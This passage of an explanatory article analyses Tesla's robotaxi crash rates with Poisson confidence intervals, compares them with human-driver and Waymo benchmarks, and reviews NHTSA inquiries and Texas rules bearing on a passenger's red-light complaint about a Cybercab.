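Both rates rest on few crashes, so chance could have moved them a long way. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is *λ*, the chance of exactly *k* crashes is:

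P(*k*) = *e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* ÷ *k*!

A 95% interval contains every value of *λ*, the expected number of crashes, that does not make the observed count too unlikely. For 14 crashes, the lower limit is 7.65, because that value would give only a 2.5% chance of 14 or more. The upper limit is 23.5, which would give only a 2.5% chance of 14 or fewer. Dividing 800,000 miles by each limit gives the rates in miles per crash.

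| Tesla's robotaxis | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 to mid-January 2026, with safety monitors | 14 | About 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Late January to September 2026, driverless | 24 | Nearly 2 million | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

The intervals overlap a great deal, so these numbers do not show that the driverless cars crash less often than the monitored ones did. The intervals also account only for chance, not for errors in the mileage, and the early mileage may well be wrong. The 700,000 were *paid* miles, which may leave out driving between passengers, while the crash count includes cars without passengers. If a third of all the driving was unpaid, the cars covered 1.2 million miles and had one crash every 86,000 miles.

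Tesla's driverless cars seem to have been crashing less often per mile, although there are too few crashes to rule out luck. Motorhead argues the opposite, that robotaxi crashes have been rising faster than miles. The monthly count did triple in August, but the fleet was growing quickly. In July, Tesla reported a total of about 380,000 unsupervised miles. If Motorhead's total is right, the cars drove some 1.6 million more by the end of September, which is plausible for a fleet of around 200 cars doing about 100 miles a day each. They crashed once every 42,000 to 63,000 miles before Tesla gave its figure and once every 89,000 to 107,000 miles afterwards, depending on how many of July's three crashes came before it.

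### "Zero notable incidents"

When Elluswamy claimed "zero notable incidents" in July 2026, driverless robotaxis had already been in at least six reported crashes by Motorhead's count, three in May and three in June. Tesla did not define "notable incidents", but Elluswamy must have meant something narrower than reportable crashes, such as crashes with serious injuries.

Even if the count really is zero, it covers only 380,000 miles. If the true rate were one incident every *M* miles, the chance of none in 380,000 miles would be *e*^(−380,000 ÷ *M*), which drops below 5% when *M* is less than about 127,000. The claim therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates worse than about one notable incident per 127,000 miles. That would be a very high rate for an event as serious as "notable" suggests. In its safety reports, Tesla puts the rate for human drivers at about one major collision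 every 699,000 miles, as TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* notes. At that rate, human drivers would have a 58% chance of covering 380,000 miles without a major collision.

### Why comparisons with human drivers mislead

In February 2026, news outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis crashed either four or eight times as often as human drivers. Fortune (2026) gave both figures, which were based on the same number of Tesla crashes and differed only in the human benchmark.

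| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Tesla's rate with monitors | Tesla's driverless rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes plus an estimate of unreported ones | 200,000 | 3.5 times as high | 2.4 times as high |
| Minor collisions, from Tesla's safety reports | 229,000 | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 9 times | 6 times |
| Major collisions, from Tesla's safety reports | 699,000 | 12 times | 8 times |

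The 500,000-mile benchmark counts only crashes that the police recorded. TechSpot reports that including unreported crashes lowers the figure to about 200,000 miles. Even that figure probably leaves out the kind of minor contact common in Tesla's filings, because a driver who touches a kerb or a dumpster at 2 mph usually drives off. Comparing all of Tesla's reported crashes with only the major collisions of human drivers would be even more misleading.

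The 500,000-mile figure also seems to be the miles Americans drive divided by the number of police-reported crashes. That number counts a two-car collision as one crash, even though two vehicles were in it. If the average crash involves 1.75 vehicles, each vehicle is in a crash about once every 286,000 miles. Tesla's rate is per vehicle, so the fair multiple for the monitored cars would be about 5 instead of 9.

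National crash figures also include a lot of highway driving, where cars meet fewer junctions, pedestrians and parked vehicles per mile than in central Austin. A human taxi driver on the same Austin streets would have a higher crash rate than the national average. On the other hand, Tesla's Cybercab service in Austin used to close at 11 p.m., which kept the cars off the road when more drunk drivers are out.

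Without safety monitors, Tesla's software would have crashed more often than once every 57,000 miles. Monitors were aboard for the first 14 crashes and prevented others, including, by a passenger's account, one with a train. Removing crashes that other drivers caused from Tesla's total would make the comparison with human drivers unfair unless the same kinds of crashes were removed from the human benchmarks, which also include people being rear-ended at red lights.

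I don't expect any reasonable corrections to show that the robotaxis were much better than human drivers in 2025. But the corrections are large and uncertain enough that neither "four times worse" nor "eight times worse" deserves much confidence.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo in NHTSA's data avoids some of these problems, because both companies have to report minor crashes. By late 2025 Waymo had reported 1,267 crashes in about 125 million miles, according to TechSpot, or one every 99,000 miles. Tesla's driverless rate is higher, at one every 83,000 miles, but Waymo's rate is well inside the interval around it, so the raw counts don't show which company crashes less often. They also don't show how serious the crashes were. Most of Waymo's reports date from before June 2025, and until then the order required companies to report more of the very minor crashes.

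Counting crashes per car is less reliable. Early in 2026, Audacy reported that Tesla's fleet of fewer than 40 cars in Austin had been in 15 crashes since June 2025, and Waymo's fleet of 200 had been in 60. That is at least 0.38 crashes per car for Tesla and 0.30 for Waymo. But a Waymo that works all day may drive several times as far as a Tesla that is parked for much of the day.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

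Waymo has done a more careful analysis. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June.

The study counts injuries, which go unreported much less often than scraped bumpers. For human drivers, Waymo uses police records from the areas where its cars operate, gives more weight to the streets they use most, and adds an estimate of the injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. It counts the vehicles in crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, so a two-car collision does not distort the comparison.

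That estimate is open to dispute, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. If Waymo had set the human figure a third too high, the 100 expected crashes would become 75, and Waymo's 18 would still be 76% fewer. A more serious concern is that Waymo analysed its own record, although outsiders can check the crash counts in NHTSA's data. The comparison is also with average drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, so Waymo's advantage over a careful, sober driver would be smaller.

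The analysis is much less informative about deaths. Americans die in traffic at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so even 270 million miles of average driving would lead to only about three deaths. The analysis also doesn't count traffic violations, such as passing stopped school buses.

Waymo's result shows that a driverless taxi service can injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but it doesn't show that Tesla's service does, because Waymo uses different sensors, maps and software and mostly drives on different streets. The 82% figure applies to Waymo's cars in the places where they drove, and even Waymo could not assume it would hold on icy roads in a new city.

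Tesla could commission the same kind of study, but it would have to publish its driverless mileage by city and road type. The result would not be precise yet. Motorhead mentions one driverless injury crash in nearly 2 million miles. The 95% interval for a single event runs from 0.025 to 5.6 events, so the true rate could be anywhere from one injury crash per 360,000 miles to one per 79 million. At one per 2 million miles, Tesla's cars would need to drive about 28 million miles to have 14 injury crashes, and the highest rate in the 95% interval for 14 crashes would still be three times the lowest.

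## Federal and state investigations and rules

NHTSA has several open inquiries into Tesla, but apparently none into whether driverless Cybercabs run red lights. Its red-light investigation covers customers' cars, which a human driver is supposed to supervise. The Cybercab inquiry that drew the most attention concerns how Tesla certified the car, not how it drives, although some reports of Clarkson's ride suggest otherwise.

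The US federal government regulates how companies build cars, and the states regulate how people, and now software, drive them. NHTSA can force a recall if a car fails a federal safety standard or has a safety defect, meaning a fault that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, even if no standard covers it. No federal standard requires an automated driving system to stop at a red light, so NHTSA would have to treat a tendency to run red lights as a defect to force a recall. Texas can treat each red light the car runs as a traffic offence.

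NHTSA investigates possible defects in stages. In a preliminary evaluation, it gathers reports and asks the manufacturer for information. If it still suspects a defect, it moves to a more detailed engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall. The public can also petition for an investigation. In a separate procedure called an audit query, NHTSA checks whether a company has met a legal duty, such as reporting crashes.

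| Inquiry | Opened | Vehicles | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ26002 | September 2026 | Cybercabs | Tesla's certification of the car | Audit query |
| PE25012 | October 2025 | Customers' Teslas with FSD | Red lights, wrong-way driving, lane errors | Preliminary evaluation |
| DP26010 | October 2026 | Driverless Model Ys and Cybercabs | Speeding in school zones | Petition, with a decision due in January |
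| EA26002 | October 2024 | Customers' Teslas with FSD | Crashes in fog, glare and dust | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| AQ25002 | 2025 | Any Tesla in a reportable crash | Late crash reports | Audit query |

The three older inquiries were still open in September 2026, according to the Texas Tribune, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a change in any of them since. None of the five inquiries stops Tesla from carrying passengers. Tesla took the Cybercab to Dallas in November while NHTSA was still examining the car's certification.

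### How Tesla certified the Cybercab

In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, which is called self-certification. No official tests and approves a new car before it goes on sale, but NHTSA may check the manufacturer's claim afterwards. Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab meets "all applicable" standards. On 3 September 2026, the day public rides began, NHTSA opened an inquiry, AQ26002, into the process and technical data behind that statement. It particularly wants to know how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

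The federal braking standard requires a foot control to operate the brakes, and the rear-visibility standard requires mirrors. Both standards cover passenger cars in general and specify the parts themselves. Tesla could argue that these requirements exist to serve a human driver and have no purpose in a car without one. In a 2016 letter to Google, which was developing a car without pedals or a steering wheel, NHTSA accepted that software could count as the "driver" in some of its standards, but not that this let Google leave out the foot control for the brakes.

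Tesla could have asked for an exemption instead. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Tesla says it doesn't need one because the car already complies. An exemption would limit Tesla to 2,500 vehicles a year, and at that rate it would need 800 years to build the two million Cybercabs Musk has talked about.

Zoox made the same argument as Tesla but later dropped it. In 2022 it self-certified its robotaxi, which also has no controls for a human driver, and NHTSA began an investigation. After about two years of stalemate, Zoox agreed to apply for an exemption. It received one in the summer of 2026 and could then begin charging passengers. This precedent is a bad sign for Tesla's legal argument, but Tesla is making it to an administration that is already rewriting the rules.

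ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) introduces AQ26002 as a probe into the Cybercab's "safety", but later makes clear that the probe concerns whether the car complies with federal rules. Readers who saw only the introduction could easily conclude that investigators were looking at the car's driving. Tesla's shares fell more than 5% in early trading that day.

AQ26002 is relevant to Clarkson's complaint only because he could not stop the car himself, and a working brake pedal would have let him. The inquiry is unlikely to show why his car drove as it did, because the records NHTSA wants concern the car's design and Tesla's reasons for certifying it, not individual rides.

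NHTSA has also issued a Special Order about the certification, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). Companies must answer such orders. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion by early December. It could accept Tesla's reading of the standards or find that the car does not comply, in which case Tesla might face a recall or have to seek an exemption, as Zoox did.

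### New rules for cars without controls

In the year before the Cybercab's launch, NHTSA began work on eight changes to its standards, including those on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and rear-view mirrors. It said in September 2026 that it hoped to finish the changes "in the coming months" and that the existing standards would apply until then.

A car generally has to meet the standards in force on the day it was built, so new rules could allow future Cybercabs without making the existing ones compliant. But NHTSA would have little reason to pursue Tesla over a missing pedal that it no longer required. Delay therefore helps Tesla, and Axios suggests that the company may be counting on the rules changing before the dispute has serious consequences. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, told investors that the company had been open with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years and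 felt it had "a partner there".

The changes NHTSA has named concern equipment, so if the agency adopted all of them, a Cybercab that ran red lights could still comply with every federal standard.

### Red lights under FSD (Supervised)

PE25012 is the federal inquiry closest to Clarkson's most serious claim. NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025 and estimated that it covered 2,882,566 Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) reports 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. Ten of the incidents injured a total of 23 people, and none was fatal.

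NHTSA divided most of the reports into three groups. The group counts happen to add up to 58, but NHTSA warns that they are not cumulative, because some complaints allege more than one kind of failure.

| Alleged behaviour | Reports under the crash-reporting order | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way | 2 | 18 | 2 |
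| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

The six crash reports in the first row are the strongest evidence. In each, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles there. Four of the crashes injured people. The drivers' complaints in that row are weaker evidence, and some drivers reported only that the car did not stop fully or that its screen displayed the wrong colour.

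In at least some of the incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven off while the light was still red. This differs from misjudging a yellow light and resembles the San Francisco test, in which a Tesla reportedly waited at a red light and then crossed too early.

Several incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland. After consulting the state's police and transport authority, NHTSA concluded that a car might make the same mistake there again. One possible cause is that the layout of the signals leads the software to respond to a light for another lane. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem at that junction, but did not say whether the remedy would help anywhere else.

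NHTSA is mainly investigating whether the software acts so unexpectedly that a driver cannot supervise it properly. Investigators are looking at what warning drivers had and how much time they had to respond. These questions do not apply to a Cybercab, because nobody in it could act on a warning.

Eight weeks later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) listed 62 complaints, up from 44, and 14 reports under the crash-reporting order, up from 11. The publicity probably prompted some of the new complaints, so the rise does not show that the software was getting worse.

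The request covers vehicle logs, video and recordings of what the centre screen displayed. For every crash, Tesla also has to provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must list each signal the software detected, whether the software identified it correctly, whether that identification conflicted with map data, and what the car planned to do. With a complete timeline, investigators could tell whether a car mistook a red light for green or detected the red light and went anyway.

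NHTSA also asked how many miles customers had driven with FSD engaged each month. Tesla's answer would help NHTSA calculate a minimum rate of incidents per mile, since drivers don't report every red-light violation. The 58 incidents amount to about one for every 50,000 cars, but that figure is a poor measure of risk because some owners use FSD every day and others hardly ever do.

Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to reply, but asked for more time. A keyword search had produced many irrelevant results, and in January Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA. Some answers were then due in February and others on 13 April. If Tesla does not answer fully, it faces the same daily fines as for breaking the crash-reporting rules, up to about $139 million.

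NHTSA does not appear to have published any conclusions or moved the case to an engineering analysis. It could close the case without a recall, as it did in April 2026 with an inquiry into a Tesla feature for moving cars remotely. NHTSA closed that inquiry after Tesla updated the software, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

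### Does this apply to the Cybercab?

The two systems both rely on cameras and share at least some FSD software. If the shared software tends to respond to the wrong signal, a car without a steering wheel will have the same problem.

The robotaxis run their own version of FSD. NHTSA opened its investigation 11 months before the Cybercab entered service, so the incidents it counted at the outset involved older software. Tesla may since have fixed the fault under investigation or introduced new ones, and the investigation is unlikely to settle this. NHTSA's request defined FSD as "all versions" and the hardware and data behind them. But NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that Tesla and the agency agreed that the answers to two of the most useful questions, about Tesla's tests and its software changes, would be "specific to FSD (Supervised)".

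Supervision makes the software in customers' cars look safer than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers prevent nine out of ten red-light violations. A Cybercab with the same software and no driver would then run ten red lights for every one that a supervised car runs. Drivers can also cause mistakes, for example by pressing the accelerator at the wrong moment, but this is probably much less common.

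The cars also drive in different places. Customers can use FSD at junctions all over the country, including ones where Tesla has never tested it. Cybercabs carry the public in only two cities, so Tesla can test the junctions there and route the cars away from difficult ones. But a taxi in central Austin meets far more traffic lights per mile than a commuter on a highway.

The PE25012 investigation makes Clarkson's claim easier to believe, because it shows that Tesla's driver-assistance software has run red lights and caused injuries. But nobody can use its figures to estimate how often a Cybercab runs red lights.

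### The school-zone petition

One open file does concern how Cybercabs drive. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received the petition alleging that Tesla's driverless cars exceed the speed limit in school zones, and on 9 October it opened DP26010 to decide whether to investigate. The agency has not yet agreed to investigate, although Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) uses the word "probe". Lambert puts the deadline for a decision at around 21 January 2027, 120 days after the petition arrived.

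The evidence is thin. NHTSA lists four incidents, which seem to be the three videos and the petition itself. A speeding video can still be fairly good evidence if it shows both the car's speed and an active school-zone sign, because it requires less interpretation than a passenger's memory of a traffic light.

If NHTSA grants the petition, it could demand logs from driverless Teslas and might look at other violations too. In PE25012, it said it might consider types of violations beyond those it had listed. Demanding those logs would be the most likely way for investigators to get data on Cybercabs and red lights. They would still have no particular reason to look at Clarkson's ride unless somebody gave them the details.

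The public might not see much of the data. In July 2025, shortly after Tesla's robotaxi service began, NHTSA asked the company about the service, including the size of its fleet. Tesla answered in meetings and requested confidentiality, and NHTSA had no public version of the answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

### Low visibility and late reports

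NHTSA's investigation EA26002 concerns FSD in fog, sun glare and airborne dust. The agency opened it as a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026, it counted nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars. Electrek reported that the agency was looking at six more incidents that might be related.

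Investigators want to know whether FSD detects when its cameras' view is impaired and warns the driver in time. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, they asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which they consider relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document's title does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded. Tesla had until 12 August to respond and received an extension for part of its answer, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

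This inquiry, too, covers only FSD with a supervising driver, and it does not cover braking for no reason. It would be relevant to Clarkson's ride if glare had hidden a signal from the cameras, but the press reports do not mention the weather or the sun's position.

AQ25002 deals with Tesla's crash reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 100 reports that Tesla may have filed late, some of them several months or more after the crash. The agency asked about failures in Tesla's databases and in the equipment that sends data from the cars. It also asked what Tesla does when a customer reports a crash that the company's own data do not confirm.

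This inquiry matters for the crash rates because any crash missing from Tesla's reports would make its cars look safer. Clarkson reported no crash, so the inquiry has no direct bearing on his story. Most of the listed reports probably concern customers' cars, since the robotaxi service was less than four months old at the time, but a fault in the reporting system could affect robotaxi reports too.

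### What Texas requires

Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry passengers or goods commercially in automated vehicles. TxDMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026) attributes the requirement to a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807. The law allows vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026). EVMagz reported that Tesla's subsidiary, Tesla Robotaxi, LLC, was on the state's list of authorised operators on the first day.

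The vehicles must obey Texas traffic law, carry a recording device and be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop, if the system fails. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) lists these conditions and a requirement that the automated driving system comply with federal law. Because of that requirement, if NHTSA found in AQ26002 that the Cybercab did not meet federal standards, Texas would have grounds to reconsider whether Tesla could use it.

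Operators must also have a plan that tells police and emergency crews how to deal with the vehicles. The authorisation is free and does not expire, though TxDMV can revoke it. Operators have 30 days to report important changes to the information in their application, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

The recording device probably could not settle a dispute like Clarkson's. Texas law describes such devices mainly as a way to retrieve data, such as speed, location, steering and braking, after an accident. These data could show that a car had not stopped at a junction, but not what colour the light was. Tesla owns the robotaxis, so outsiders would generally need its consent or a court order to retrieve the data.

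TxDMV began taking public complaints about commercial automated vehicles in June. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) describes the process as one for serious public safety concerns. According to The Dallas Express, the department says it is unlikely to act on cases below a threshold in the Texas Penal Code. The threshold is probably the code's definition of "serious bodily injury", which covers injuries that create a substantial risk of death or cause lasting harm. A ride that frightened a passenger but hurt nobody would be unlikely to qualify, unless the department decided that the car's behaviour could easily cause such an injury.

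### Who gets the ticket

When an automated driving system is engaged, Texas traffic law treats the system's owner as the vehicle's operator, whether or not the owner is in the car. A passenger in the front of a Cybercab is therefore not its driver, and if Clarkson's car ran a red light, any citation should have gone to Tesla. The distinction between owning the system and owning the car may matter more when customers own Cybercabs, because Tesla could still own the software.

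Running a red light in Texas usually carries a fine of up to $200, which is trivial for Tesla. Texas can also suspend a human driver's licence after four convictions for moving violations within a year, but that threshold would make little sense for a company with hundreds of cars on the road all day. The more serious threat to an operator like Tesla is that TxDMV could restrict or withdraw its authorisation.

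Austin's police can stop a Cybercab and cite its operator, but they would normally have to see the violation. Texas banned red-light cameras in 2019, so there is usually no official record when a car runs a light with no officer nearby. State law prevents local governments from making their own rules for automated vehicles, so Austin cannot require a safety monitor or limit the number of Cybercabs. The city can still close streets, collect residents' complaints and enforce parking rules. Most of Waymo's tickets in Austin have been for parking violations.

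None of the press accounts mentions a police stop, a citation or an official complaint after Clarkson's ride. That is weak evidence against his story, because most drivers who run a red light don't get a ticket. He could still file a complaint with NHTSA, which accepts them from anyone, with or without a crash. Of the 58 incidents NHTSA listed when it opened its red-light investigation, 44 came from complaints.
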